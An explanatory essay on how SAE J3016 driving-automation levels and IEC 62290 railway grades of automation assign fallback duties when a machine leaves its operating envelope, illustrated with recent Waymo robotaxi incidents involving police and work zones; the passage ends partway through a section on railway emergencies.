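# Who decides outside the operating envelope: automation levels and safe-halt fallbacks on road and rail, and their transfer to other machines

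## Who decides when a machine leaves its operating envelope

Engineers design every automated machine for a limited range of conditions, called its operating envelope. A driverless taxi might need mapped city streets and tolerable weather, and a driverless metro train might need a track closed to the public. The designers have to decide beforehand who or what will act when these conditions no longer hold. The best-known answers are in two technical standards. SAE J3016, for road vehicles, sorts driving automation into levels, partly by who acts when the automation cannot continue. IEC 62290, for urban railways, divides the functions of running a train between staff and the automated system.

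A recent case shows why this question needs settling. On 6 November 2026, California Highway Patrol officers slowed and held traffic on Interstate 280 in San Francisco while there was debris on the road, a routine manoeuvre known as a traffic break. A driverless car from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, came up to the patrol cars, and passengers in another vehicle filmed what followed. Potter's *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well* reports that the car edged toward an opening beside the patrol cars and paused, an officer swerved a cruiser into the gap, and the car moved back into its lane. The Highway Patrol had not been in touch with Waymo, according to Police1's *Driverless Waymo tries to pass CHP traffic break*, and it was unclear whether the car had a passenger.

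The car's software first chose what to do next, and an officer overruled it by blocking the way. Waymo keeps remote staff who might have advised the car, but the officers had no contact with them. Five days later, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state. It cited this incident and one from the day before it, in which three Waymos drove into a closed work zone on US 101 near Burlingame, as reported in CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Waymo then suspended its commercial freeway rides everywhere. It told Kelety (2026), in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, that the US 101 encounters had caused no injuries or collisions.

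### The envelope, and what happens at its edge

For road vehicles, the operating envelope is formally called the operational design domain (ODD). SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), usually cited as J3016, defines it as the conditions under which a system is "specifically designed to function". The manufacturer sets these conditions, which can include road type, weather, daylight, speed, geography and the presence of lane markings. They must all hold at once. One of the document's examples is a vehicle confined to a military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 mph. The conditions don't necessarily reflect the system's technical ability, since a manufacturer may also set limits for revenue or to manage its business risk.

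A machine leaves its operating envelope when conditions are no longer those it was designed for, whether or not it detects the change. J3016 is slightly looser and leaves the automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that do all of the driving, to determine when a change calls for action. For example, a highway feature may need visible lane lines. When the paint fades for a short stretch, the system continues by using its map and the car ahead, but when the lines later disappear for longer, it prompts the person in the driver's seat to take over. Some tolerance is sensible, because otherwise a patch of worn paint would end the trip. But this approach relies on the system to detect when it has reached its own limits, so if the software misses the change, it issues no takeover request and starts no fallback.

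Fallback is what a person or the machine does after the machine leaves its operating envelope or a relevant failure occurs. Under J3016, a person performing the fallback can either keep driving or bring the vehicle to a minimal risk condition, a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue. An ADS performing the fallback can only bring the vehicle to a minimal risk condition.

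A safe halt is any fallback that ends with the machine stopped, on road, rail or elsewhere, whether or not the stopped machine is actually safe. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) prefers the term "minimal risk condition" to "safe condition" and cites Stolte and colleagues' definition of a safe state as one in which the system poses no unreasonable risk. A car stopped in a live freeway lane at night may have reached the least risky condition available to it and still pose an unreasonable risk.

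### Exits, failures and hard cases

Three different things can go wrong, and news reports tend to run them together.

In a component failure, something in the machine stops working, though the road may be ordinary. J3016 gives the examples of a radar sensor, a computing module and a burst tyre. In an envelope exit, every part works but conditions have moved outside the envelope. A hard case is harder to pin down, because the machine is still inside its envelope and nothing has broken, yet the system cannot find a way forward or picks a bad one. SAE International describes a driverless vehicle that meets unannounced roadworks inside its ODD. The vehicle signals to a person elsewhere that it cannot get round, receives a new path, and finishes the trip. This is not a fallback, because the ADS performs the whole driving task throughout.

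Another example from the same document is a feature whose ODD includes only freeways in good repair and "not under construction". The same cones in the same lane are an envelope exit for this car and a hard case for the other, because the manufacturers defined the envelopes differently. An exit calls for a fallback, while a hard case calls only for competent driving. A manufacturer that defines a wide envelope therefore turns exits into hard cases and takes on the job of handling them. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide to J3016, says that by stating a feature's level and its ODD, the developer makes "a promise to the public" about what the feature can do.

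It is unclear whether the Waymo incidents were hard cases inside the operating envelope or unnoticed exits from it. The DMV's account mentions no broken part. For the earlier work-zone entries, which led Waymo to recall nearly 3,900 vehicles in June 2026, Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* relays TechCrunch's reporting that the software either gave priority to avoiding other hazards or failed to recognise the work zone. Both would be hard cases handled badly if work zones were inside the envelope, but if they were outside it, failing to recognise one would be an unnoticed exit. The traffic break raises the same doubt. Billy Riggs of the University of San Francisco, quoted in WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026), says automated vehicles identify everything on the roadway but often "can't understand context". For example, a vehicle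 can easily detect a patrol car without understanding that it must stay behind it.

A failure can also shrink a machine's operating envelope. A car that has lost its radar, for example, may still be fit to drive on a clear day but not in fog. *Evaluation of Remote Driver Performance in Urban Environment Operational Design Domains* (2025) uses one trigger for both failures and exits from the envelope. The fallback must start once the system can no longer meet the requirements that follow from its ODD, whether because of its own limits or a fault. A single trigger is convenient for designers, but it obscures a practical difference, since engineers can build a self-test for a radar but have no comparable test for a situation that none of them foresaw.

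### Four places the decision can go

**A person on board.** Under J3016, a vehicle whose ADS cannot always perform its own fallback needs a "fallback-ready user" (fallback user, for short). This person need not watch the road but must be qualified to drive and receptive to a takeover request, which signals that they must act. The system continues driving for "at least several seconds" after the request. In one J3016 example, which is close to the Interstate 280 case, a traffic-jam feature reaches emergency responders who are directing traffic off at an exit. The feature issues a takeover request, and the person drives.

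Having somebody in the car does not guarantee a human fallback, though. In Los Angeles in late November 2025, a Waymo carrying a passenger came to a street that police vehicles had blocked, turned onto an open one, and drove through an intersection where officers were making a felony arrest, according to *Waymo driverless taxi takes passenger into apparent police standoff* (El-Bawab, Stone and Looft, 2025). Under J3016, a passenger has no role in operating the vehicle, so nobody in that car could serve as the fallback.

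A person at a distance may either drive the vehicle or assist it. In remote driving, the person steers and brakes in real time. In remote assistance, the person gives information or advice while the automated driving system (ADS) keeps driving, so the assistant may decide what the vehicle does next without performing the driving task. For example, if a car stops for a large object in its lane, an assistant who sees through the cameras that the object is an empty bag can tell the car to proceed.

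A police officer at the scene fits neither role. SAE International gives the example of an officer who tells drivers over a loudspeaker to ignore a stop sign. It concludes that the officer is not a remote driver, because the officer has only created conditions for the ADS to sense. On that reading, the patrol cars on Interstate 280 were part of the driving environment. California has since moved toward giving officers a more direct say, through rules announced in the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). According to a summary by the trucking site CDLLife, companies must answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds, and local emergency officials may declare temporary zones to clear autonomous vehicles from an emergency.

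**The machine might continue with reduced capability**, for example by going more slowly or giving up lane changes. J3016 permits a "limp-home mode", and even a short time outside the ODD, but only on the way to a stop. Other writers treat continued driving as an aim in itself. In *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026), the capabilities that must survive a fault depend on whether the vehicle is to keep driving in a degraded state or only reach its minimal risk condition. The choice affects what the manufacturer has to build, because a car that must finish its trip needs working sensors and brakes for miles, while one that only has to pull over may need them for less than a minute.

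The machine itself may decide to halt, either on the shoulder or in its lane. This requires the least of people in the moment, but somebody still has to decide when the machine moves again. Axios' *Waymo robotaxi blocks EMS responding to Austin mass shooting* (2026) describes a Waymo that stood across a street in front of an ambulance. A police officer talked to the company through the car's speaker system, and after at least a minute the car drove off into a parking garage.

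The manufacturer chooses among these recipients well before any of them has to act, and a regulator can change the operating envelope. Potter (2026) reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the DMV modified Waymo's deployment permit on 11 November. The company's driverless cars may not use freeways until it can show that they reliably detect and respond to work zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

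### Three senses of "responsible"

Saying that someone was responsible for what a car did can mean any of three things, each of which can be true without the others: that the person was performing the task, with hands on the wheel or at a remote console; that the design expected the person to perform it; or that the law holds the person liable.

J3016 deals only in the design sense. A "role" in it is the role expected of a person or system, whatever either actually does. A driver who neglects the road while cruise control is on is still the driver, and a fallback user who has improperly fallen asleep is still the fallback user. If the sleeper's car reaches the edge of its envelope, the software is performing the task and the sleeper is the one meant by design to take it over. J3016 cannot settle whether a court would hold the sleeper, the manufacturer, or both liable. SAE International notes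 that its assignment of roles concerns technical aspects of operation rather than legal ones.

On Interstate 280 the performing sense and the design sense coincided, because the software was driving and no one else was meant to. Software cannot pay a fine, so liability had to fall elsewhere. Potter found no report of a citation. According to CDLLife, though, California's new rules allow police to send the manufacturer a "Notice of AV Noncompliance" when one of its vehicles commits a moving violation.

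The senses need separating because readers can easily mistake a true statement in one sense for a claim in another. "The human was responsible" may accurately describe how a vehicle was designed without showing whether any human could have acted in time.

### What a technical standard is, and why regulators borrow from it

A technical standard is a document in which experts agree on terms, methods or requirements so that separate firms and authorities can use the same ones. It is legally binding only when a law or contract makes it so. SAE International, an association of engineers, issued J3016 in 2014 and revised it in 2021 jointly with the International Organization for Standardization. J3016 is voluntary, and it defines terms without setting performance requirements. In *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021), an interview published by SAE International, the chair of the responsible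 committee compared it to a constitution, with which more specialised groups would keep their own definitions consistent. IEC 62290 comes from the International Electrotechnical Commission, which publishes standards for electrical technology.

Regulators borrow such terms because a law about automated vehicles has to specify which vehicles it covers, and the industry has already agreed on words for that. One of J3016's stated purposes is to help answer these questions of scope. The US Department of Transportation used the six levels in its Federal Automated Vehicles Policy, and according to Heavy Duty Trucking, this made J3016 the de facto global standard. However, the manufacturer assigns the level based on what it intended the feature to do, and no test can conclusively verify it. Duties that a rule attaches to a level therefore depend partly on the manufacturer's own description.

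### Two assumptions

Both standards assume that a person can take over in time, which means noticing the signal, understanding the situation and acting before harm is done. Every allocation to someone on board or at a distance depends on this assumption. J3016 gives no figure more precise than "several seconds" and requires only that the request come early enough for an appropriate response, which amounts to restating the assumption.

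They also depend on the assumption that a halted machine is safe. This applies to allocations to a human as well as to the machine, since a vehicle whose fallback user never responds may have a last-resort function that stops it where it is. But J3016's wording is narrower than the way people use it, because a minimal risk condition is supposed to reduce the risk of a crash. Police1 reports that during a San Francisco power cut in 2025, driverless cars stopped at dead traffic lights and in the middle of intersections, where a car can block a whole street without touching anything. The Waymo in Austin hit nobody, but it created a risk to whoever was waiting for the ambulance, which the J3016 definition does not count.

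## How SAE J3016 assigns the fallback

The levels in J3016 depend on who does which part of the driving. SAE International calls the moment-to-moment work the dynamic driving task (DDT) and lists six parts of it: steering, controlling speed, watching the road, responding to what is there, planning manoeuvres, and signalling to others with lights, horn or gestures. The DDT does not include deciding where and when to travel. It also excludes the fallback, which SAE International treats as a separate function because a system may drive well inside its ODD and still be unable to handle every exit from it.

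### Four questions and six levels

Four criteria determine a feature's place on the scale: who steers and controls speed, who watches the road and responds to it, who performs the fallback, and whether the feature has a limited ODD.

| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road and responding | Fallback | Limited ODD? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no driving automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
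| 1, driver assistance | Driver and system | Driver | Driver | Yes |
| 2, partial driving automation | System | Driver | Driver | Yes |
| 3, conditional driving automation | System | System | Fallback user | Yes |
| 4, high driving automation | System | System | System | Yes |
| 5, full driving automation | System | System | System | No |

At Level 1 the system handles either steering or speed, and at Level 2 it handles both. It must do so continuously and respond to traffic. A car with only automatic emergency braking is at Level 0 because the braking is momentary. A car with only conventional cruise control is also at Level 0 because the system holds a set speed regardless of what the car in front does.

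Two steps in the table matter most for the fallback. The job of watching the road passes from the driver to the system between Levels 2 and 3, and responsibility for the fallback passes to the system between Levels 3 and 4. Tellis, of Ford, calls each step a "bright line" in *Automated Vehicle Research (AVR) Project Deliverables*, which presents the work of six carmakers that had turned the levels into a sequence of yes-or-no questions for their own designers. The fourth question is whether the feature relies on the driver to take over if it is not operating normally; if so, the feature is Level 3.

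A higher automation level doesn't necessarily require more advanced technology. SAE International points out that driverless airport shuttles have run at Level 4 for decades because they follow a fixed course behind barriers that keep everything else out. A Level 3 feature for open roads in bad weather needs far more capable technology, even though it can ask a person to take over. A level therefore means little without its ODD, and SAE International calls the pair a "usage specification". It also treats the levels as names rather than ranks and rules out fractions such as 2.5.

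### An envelope exit, level by level

Tellis works through one case at several automation levels. A car in a traffic jam on a straight road has an automated feature on when it comes to debris that has fallen from a truck. The feature's ODD does not include debris.

At Level 2 the driver has to deal with the debris. The system steers and keeps its distance from the car in front, but it need not recognise the debris, so the driver may get no warning. SAE International expects the driver to supervise throughout and to take over the entire task immediately when necessary, in this case by steering round the debris or stopping. No responsibility is handed over, because the driver has held it throughout. The weakness of this arrangement is that drivers may be tempted to look away after a feature has worked well for an hour, so under Tellis's design principles manufacturers should not encourage this.

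Level 3 has more steps. The ADS must first detect that it is about to reach the limit of its ODD. According to Tellis, it must do this early enough for someone who was not watching the road to take over before the car reaches that limit. It then issues a takeover request and keeps driving for "at least several seconds" while the fallback user looks up, grasps what is happening and takes the controls. The ADS disengages an appropriate time after the request, or immediately if the user asks it to.

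After taking over from a Level 3 feature, the user decides whether a minimal risk condition (MRC) is needed and how to reach it. In SAE International's example, a traffic-jam feature meets a crash scene, and the user drives round the crash and carries on without the car reaching an MRC. If the car can no longer be driven, the user has to bring it to a stop.

The ADS can provide several seconds of continued driving more easily in some cases than in others. If it detects debris from far enough away, it works normally until the car arrives. But SAE International also gives the example of a failed radar sensor, which leaves the ADS unable to reliably detect objects in its path. The ADS issues a request and keeps driving for several seconds while slowing down. The lower speed reduces the danger, but the user may not yet understand the road ahead, so neither the user nor the ADS may be monitoring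 it reliably during that time.

Besides takeover requests, SAE International expects the user to respond to evident vehicle failures, whether or not the ADS reports them. The user should feel the car pull to one side when a front tyre bursts and take over, but is not expected to notice the glass dropping out of a door mirror. SAE International calls this "receptivity" and distinguishes it from monitoring, just as a person can hear a fire alarm without having been listening for one. A failing suspension part, however, may be much harder to notice than an alarm. Tellis acknowledged that it is difficult to bring back a driver who has stopped attending to the road, and listed the Level 3 interface as something that still "requires invention".

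At Level 4 the ADS must be able to reach the MRC by itself. When the car nears the debris, the ADS may prompt the person in the driver's seat to take over, but that person is now a passenger and may be asleep. If the passenger doesn't respond, the ADS performs the fallback and stops the car, ending the trip early. SAE International does not call the prompt a request to intervene, because safety doesn't depend on a reply.

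Depending on what has failed and where, the ADS might stop in its lane, move onto the shoulder, or return the vehicle to its depot. To do this after a failure it needs backup equipment, and SAE International's examples include a second computing module and a backup power supply. The ADS may also delay handing over the driving task when a passenger asks for it. In a tight bend it may hand over gradually, and in a high-speed convoy with small gaps it may wait until the car has left the convoy, because a human driver might not manage such gaps safely. At Level 3, however, the user's request takes effect at once, because the user must be able to rescue the car from a fault the ADS hasn't detected.

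A Level 5 feature has no ODD, so the debris cannot take it outside one. The ADS must be able to drive wherever a typically skilled person could reasonably drive an ordinary car, and such a person could get past some debris or wait for it to be cleared. Level 5 allows only legal or commercial limits. An ADS that can handle every road in the United States still counts as Level 5 if the law keeps it out of Canada.

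SAE International lists white-out snowstorms, flooded roads and glare ice as conditions that human drivers cannot manage either. In these conditions, a Level 5 ADS performs the fallback, for example by pulling over and waiting for the weather to change. So even a Level 5 car has an operating envelope in the general sense, limited by what a human driver can handle. The formal definitions do not quite fit this case, because a fallback follows either a system failure or an exit from the ODD, and a flooded road is neither for a feature that has no ODD. SAE International still calls the response a fallback in a note.

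### When a Level 3 user does not respond

A fallback user who has fallen asleep, for example, may not respond in time to the ADS's request to intervene. The vehicle may have what SAE International calls a failure mitigation strategy for this case, which brings it to a controlled stop wherever it is. If traffic clears and the user does not take over from a traffic-jam feature, for instance, the car might stop in its lane and switch on its hazard lamps.

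The controlled stop does not count as a fallback, because the fallback was the user's to perform and the user failed to perform it. The stop is a function of the vehicle rather than the ADS, and SAE International places it outside the scope of the levels. It is also optional, so a car without it can still be Level 3. J3016 does not say what would happen to a sleeping user in such a car.

A Level 4 ADS that halts in its lane has reached an MRC, but a Level 3 car that halts in the same lane because its user is asleep has only mitigated a failure. The two stops look the same to an onlooker, and the danger from the traffic behind may be identical. The distinction is still useful because it reflects what the manufacturer relied on to bring the car to rest. A manufacturer that claims Level 4 is claiming that the ADS can handle an exit from its operating envelope without human help. At Level 3,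 the manufacturer relies on the user to take over, and the stop in the lane is a backup in case the user does not.

Level 4 and 5 vehicles may also have a last resort of this sort, for rare events that disable the ADS itself. SAE International's example is a car that loses its main power and then its backup power. Nothing is left to carry out a fallback, so the car stops in place.

Level 3 features that can sometimes stop the vehicle on their own also cause confusion. A feature might pull over by itself when there is a clear shoulder but need the user when there isn't. SAE International classes this as Level 3, however often there is a shoulder, because the user must still be ready for the times when there isn't one.

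### Help from a distance

Remote assistance differs from remote driving mainly in who performs the driving task; distance matters little. A remote assistant may revise the vehicle's goals but does not choose its destination, while a remote driver has authority to overrule the ADS. Someone who holds down a key fob button while a car parks itself is a remote driver, whether standing beside the car or sitting in the back seat, and must release the button if something such as a dog gets in the way.

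The industry has kept to this division. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium's best practice on remote assistance (AVSC, 2023) describes it as guidance without direct control of the vehicle. When circumstances exceed what the ADS was designed for, it is supposed to reach an MRC, and it can also ask for assistance. A Level 4 vehicle should therefore end up stopped if the connection drops or nobody answers.

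In AutoVision News' *AVSC Best Practice Defines Differences Between Remote Assistance & Remote Driving*, the safety researcher Philip Koopman says that remote assistance exists to keep vehicles available for service and has no safety-critical job, so frequent calls for help might be expensive but are not in themselves a safety problem. He sees the danger in a vehicle that should call but doesn't, because it is "driving confused without realizing it". This is another case of the unnoticed exit, and remote staff can't help with it if they wait for the vehicle to call them.

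Koopman's point holds only if the remote person is an assistant. J3016 also includes a remote fallback user, who is not in the driver's seat of a Level 3 vehicle but must take over when the ADS issues a request. In SAE International's example, a driverless Level 3 vehicle comes to a crash scene where emergency staff are rerouting traffic. It issues a takeover request, and the remote user drives it past the scene over a wireless link. Both the remote user's role and the link are safety-critical in this case.

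A car with no one in the driver's seat can therefore be at Level 3. The feature is at Level 3 if the ADS sometimes needs the remote person to perform the fallback, and at Level 4 if the ADS can always bring the car to an MRC by itself, a difference passengers would not see until the connection failed. A Level 4 feature stays at Level 4 even if a remote driver often chooses to step in.

A fallback user outside the car also loses some of the cues the role depends on. A person in the driver's seat can feel a burst tyre through the steering and the seat, but a remote user can't unless equipment relays it. SAE International permits a Level 3 vehicle built for driverless operation only if the remote user can be receptive to evident vehicle failures as well as to requests. It does not describe how a manufacturer would do this.

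GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, a proposal to a UN working group, addresses "remote intervention" and "remote interaction", two terms whose definitions the group had not agreed on. It proposes to treat both as support for an ADS that continues to perform the whole driving task, so neither term would cover remote driving. The document cites the 2021 edition of J3016 among its references.

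### What a level describes

A feature's level reflects its design intent, so a single failure does not change it. SAE International gives the example of a feature designed for Level 5 that encounters a road it can't drive on. The feature is still Level 5, though evidently deficient. Likewise, a prototype designed for Level 4 is still Level 4 while a test driver sits behind the wheel ready to intervene. The test driver is there because the design is unproven, and the finished product would not have one.

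This makes sense for a classification, since otherwise a car would change level every time something went wrong. It also means a company can correctly label a feature that performs badly. "Level 4" means that nobody in the car should need to act, but only the ADS's performance record can show how often it manages without help.

The level describes the feature that is switched on, not the car. One car might have adaptive cruise control at Level 1, highway assistance at Level 2, a traffic-jam feature at Level 3 and automated valet parking at Level 4, all using much of the same hardware. On a single trip, the person in the driver's seat could be a driver on the way to the freeway, a fallback user in the jam and a driver again when the traffic clears. Each change alters what that person must do when the car leaves the feature's operating envelope, though the seat, the wheel and perhaps the dashboard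 look much the same. Someone who believes the Level 3 feature is on when the Level 2 feature is on instead may wait for a warning that the system is not designed to give.

SAE International therefore advises against the term "automated vehicle" and prefers phrases such as "Level 3 ADS-equipped vehicle". The exception is a vehicle built only for driverless operation, where the feature and the vehicle have the same level.

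### How the editions changed the fallback

SAE International published the first edition of J3016 in January 2014. It largely adopted the levels that the German Federal Highway Research Institute had set out in a 2013 report on the legal consequences of automation. SAE International added a sixth level, for full automation, and supporting terms that included the DDT and the minimal risk condition. The first edition used "driving mode" where later editions use ODD. SAE International later rejected "driving mode" as imprecise because it leaves out many of the relevant conditions, so the idea of an envelope exit must also have been vague in the first edition.

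Most of the present Level 3 arrangement was in place by the second edition, in September 2016. SAE International's *J3016* (2016) lists among its changes clearer distinctions between the lower levels, a clearer scope and new supporting terms. Its notes on the fallback already refer to the ODD, provide for "at least several seconds" of continued driving, and let the user decide whether an MRC is necessary. They require Level 4 and 5 systems to perform the fallback and reach an MRC themselves.

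The June 2018 edition made smaller changes. SAE International added a note clarifying that a Level 3 feature does not qualify as Level 4 just because it can pull over when there is a shoulder. The committee also debated whether a vehicle built only for driverless operation could be at Level 3, with a remote user as its fallback. It kept such vehicles at Levels 4 and 5 for the time being and left the question for the next revision, which it planned to carry out with the International Organization for Standardization (ISO).

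That revision appeared in April 2021 and changed the fallback more than the previous revision had. SAE and ISO experts worked on it in a joint group formed in 2018, according to Open Road Law Blog's *SAE Updates J3016 Standard for Automated Driving Systems with More Clarity* (2021). ISO's counterpart, a "publicly available specification" numbered PAS 22736, is technically equivalent and differs only in number, name and minor editorial points.

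SAE International listed a clearer distinction between Levels 3 and 4 among the main 2021 revisions. In the 2018 text, a Level 3 ADS could issue a "request to intervene" to its user and a Level 4 ADS could issue one to its passenger, but only the Level 3 user had to respond. The 2021 text uses the phrase only for Level 3, so a driver who hears such a request can now infer, at least in principle, that the car needs a response.

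The definition of the MRC also changed. In 2018 it was "a condition" that reduced the risk of a crash, and in 2021 it became a "stable, stopped" one. A manufacturer might have argued under the older wording that a car crawling along the shoulder at walking pace had reached its MRC, but the newer wording requires the car to stop. The change made it much easier to identify when the fallback ends, and it also tied minimal risk to standing still.

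Several other changes in the 2021 edition gave the ADS more latitude. A new note has the ADS determine when a temporary change, such as faded lane lines, calls for a fallback. Another lets it operate outside its ODD for a time while performing the fallback. In the 2018 edition, pulling the passenger emergency lever in a driverless vehicle led to an MRC. In the 2021 edition, it could lead to an MRC, for example if there is a shoulder, or only to a stop in the vehicle's path.

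The 2021 edition also reworded the timing requirement. In 2018 the request had to come early enough for "a typical person" to respond appropriately to the situation, which at least suggested a benchmark that an experimenter could test on ordinary drivers. In 2021 it has to come early enough for the fallback user to do so, and the definition of that user now includes being "properly qualified". Whether the warning is adequate therefore depends on who the manufacturer assumes the user is.

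The joint group settled the question left open in 2018 by allowing driverless vehicles at Level 3 with a remote fallback user. It also defined remote assistance and remote driving as separate terms. It gave failure mitigation its own definition and limited the term to vehicles with an ADS. In 2018 the term had also covered Level 2 cars that brake to a halt when the driver stops supervising.

SAE International's April 2021 edition of J3016 seems to be the latest. A standards retailer still listed it as current in March 2026.

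### What J3016 leaves to others

J3016 sets no performance requirements, so a feature cannot comply with it or violate it in the way that a brake can pass or fail a brake test. If a company advertises a feature as Level 4 but sometimes relies on a remote person to perform the fallback, J3016 gives grounds for calling the feature Level 3, but not for calling it unsafe. The 2021 edition is stricter than the 2018 edition about avoiding safety judgments. It removes the word "safe" from the 2018 description of a Level 2 driver, who intervened as necessary "to maintain safe operation of the vehicle".

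J3016 also does not assign legal liability. SAE International warns that words such as "driver" and "operate" may have different meanings in law, and it avoids "control" almost entirely because engineers and lawyers use the word differently. Legislators who adopt the levels must therefore decide what legal duties a fallback user has to other road users.

The third omission is that J3016 requires a Level 4 ADS to reach an MRC but does not specify when a stopping place is acceptable. SAE International says the choice of place could take account of the relative risks of continuing, pulling off the road and stopping in place, but it offers no method for comparing them and sets no limit on the remaining risk. A designer could satisfy the definition with a car that always halts in its lane. The carmakers in Tellis's project preferred the term "safe harbor", which a Level 4 system must find before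 the car leaves its ODD. They had not agreed on what would qualify as one either, and they listed common principles for the MRC as work still to be done with government and the rest of the industry.

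## How IEC 62290 divides functions between staff and system

Besides driving, a metro driver watches the track, closes the doors, checks that nobody is caught in them, and deals with a fire or a passenger who has fallen ill. If the railway takes the driver out of the cab, other staff or the automated system must do these jobs. IEC 62290 lists them as functions and specifies which ones the system must perform at each Grade of Automation (GoA).

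### What the standards cover

IEC 62290 covers the equipment that controls trains and manages traffic on an urban passenger line, from the trackside signalling to the computers in the control centre. IEC's *Railway applications* (2014), the second edition of Part 1, limits the standard to lines whose guideway is "segregated from general road and pedestrian traffic". The line must also continuously transmit data and supervise each train's movements, so a railway on which train and track exchange data only at fixed points falls outside the standard.

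The series has four parts. Part 1 sets out the concepts and the grades, and Part 2 specifies what each function must do and whether it is mandatory or optional at a given grade. Part 3 assigns the functions to particular equipment. Part 4, which IEC was still considering in 2025, is to define the interfaces between pieces of equipment, so that an operator can buy the equipment from different suppliers.

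Like J3016, the series is voluntary, and each transport authority decides how to apply it. IEC warns that it uses terms such as "safe station departure" without analysing any hazards, and that the safety level of each function depends on a risk analysis for the particular line.

A companion standard, IEC 62267 (IEC's *Railway applications*, 2009), gives the safety requirements needed to compensate for the absence of a driver or attendant. It identifies whom and what to protect, including passengers, staff, the emergency services and the public. It also lists the hazardous situations that arise under each function, with possible safeguards. A separate technical report, IEC's *Railway applications* (2011), contains the generic hazard analysis behind the standard, which an authority can use as a starting point for its own analysis.

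Unless the transport authority asks for it, IEC 62267 does not apply to airport people movers, cable-hauled systems, or intercity and main-line trains, which usually run partly through open country. If a city converts an old line to driverless running, the standard covers the new subsystems but not the hazards of the existing line.

### The functions and who holds them

The 2014 edition of IEC 62290-1 lists twelve basic functions in six groups.

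| Group | Function | GoA0, on-sight | GoA1, non-automated | GoA2, semi-automated | GoA3, driverless | GoA4, unattended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe movement | Safe route | Staff (system controls points) | System | System | System | System |
| | Safe separation of trains | Staff | System | System | System | System |
| | Safe speed | Staff | Staff, partly supervised by system | System | System | System |
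| Driving | Acceleration and braking | Staff | Staff | System | System | System |
| Supervising the track | Preventing collisions with obstacles | Staff | Staff | Staff | System | System |
| | Preventing collisions with people | Staff | Staff | Staff | System | System |
| Supervising passenger transfer | Controlling doors | Staff | Staff | Staff | Staff | System |
| | Preventing injuries between cars or at the platform edge | Staff | Staff | Staff | Staff | System |
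| | Safe starting conditions | Staff | Staff | Staff | Staff | System |
| Operating the train | Putting it into or out of operation | Staff | Staff | Staff | Staff | System |
| | Supervising its status | Staff | Staff | Staff | Staff | System |
| Emergencies | Detecting and managing them | Staff | Staff | Staff | Staff | System and/or control-centre staff |

At GoA1 the system sets safe routes and keeps trains apart, while the driver accelerates and brakes according to the signals. At GoA2 the system also controls speed and drives the train. The driver stays in the front cab to watch the track and stop the train if there is a hazard, and staff are still responsible for safe departure from each station.

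Only two functions pass from staff to the system between GoA2 and GoA3. Both required a person to watch the track through the front window, which is why IEC says that GoA3 needs additional measures. The step from GoA3 to GoA4 moves the most functions. Five pass to the system, and a sixth, handling emergencies, may pass wholly or partly.

The table sets a minimum level of automation for each grade. The system must perform every function marked "System", but it may also perform functions marked "Staff", for which people remain responsible. A GoA2 line can therefore have automatic doors, and staff on two lines of the same grade may have quite different jobs.

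IEC 62267 has its own version of the table, which the Office of Rail and Road, Britain's rail safety regulator, reprints from the European edition in *Goal-setting Principles for Railway Health and Safety* (2024). This version explicitly allows either staff or the system to supervise passenger transfer at GoA3. It also assigns acceleration and braking at GoA2 to staff, which looks like a mistake, since automatic driving separates GoA2 from GoA1.

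### One fault at three grades

Automatic train protection (ATP) enforces a train's permitted speed and its movement authority, which is permission to run as far as a specific location. Whether a person or a computer is driving, ATP commands the emergency brake if the train exceeds its permitted speed. To leave enough room to stop, the "safe braking model" in IEC's *Railway applications* (2025), the third edition of Part 1, allows for a combination of worst-case conditions and failures.

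ATP can stop the train, but it can't find out what went wrong or get the passengers to a station. When a train's onboard control equipment fails between two stations and the brakes stop the train, that first response is the same at GoA2, GoA3 and GoA4, but what happens next depends on the grade.

At GoA2 the driver is already at the controls and has been watching the track. Once the control centre agrees, the driver can continue on sight, driving manually and slowly enough to stop short of any obstacle. The train is then in effect running temporarily at GoA0, and relies on the driver's observation instead of the equipment's protection.

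A GoA3 train has an attendant on board, but the attendant may be at the far end of the train helping a passenger. According to Europe's Rail, the European Union's rail research partnership, the attendant can take control in an emergency or when equipment has failed. The attendant must first reach a driving position and, unlike a GoA2 driver, has not been watching the track. However, the train is standing still, so the attendant has time to look around before moving it, an advantage that a fallback user in a moving car lacks.

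At GoA4 nobody on board can drive. Under the Office of Rail and Road's principles, a train that has stopped away from a station may not move again until its onboard control system confirms that it is safe. If no confirmation arrives within a set time, the train counts as "failed in service" and the control centre starts a recovery plan that the operator and the track owner have already agreed. The plan may allow a "limp home" configuration. Otherwise, staff make the track and the train safe to approach before a team goes out to recover or evacuate the train.

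After an evacuation, the regulator allows three ways of moving the failed train. A qualified person can board it and drive from a console, someone in the control room can drive it remotely with a clear view of the track ahead, or another train can push or pull it away. The recovery train's driver may need cameras on the failed train, or an assistant standing at its front, to see the path ahead. Both the onboard and the remote driver must keep to a speed limit.

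All three methods depend on a human driver. GoA4 removes the driver from ordinary running, but the railway still needs someone with the same skill when the equipment fails. That person has to travel to the train or have a working remote link to it. How quickly help arrives depends on where the operator stations its staff.

People also keep much of the authority to restart. If an unattended train's obstacle detector has applied the brakes, the regulator says that only an authorised person should let the train continue. That person must first record the suspected cause, how it was resolved, and that it is safe to go on. The same applies after somebody has opened a door without permission. The system can halt the train on weak evidence because a needless stop usually only causes a delay, while a mistaken restart could kill someone.

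### Why people can keep the emergencies

At GoA4, the IEC 62290 table assigns every function to the system alone except emergency management, which the system, the control centre staff, or both may handle.

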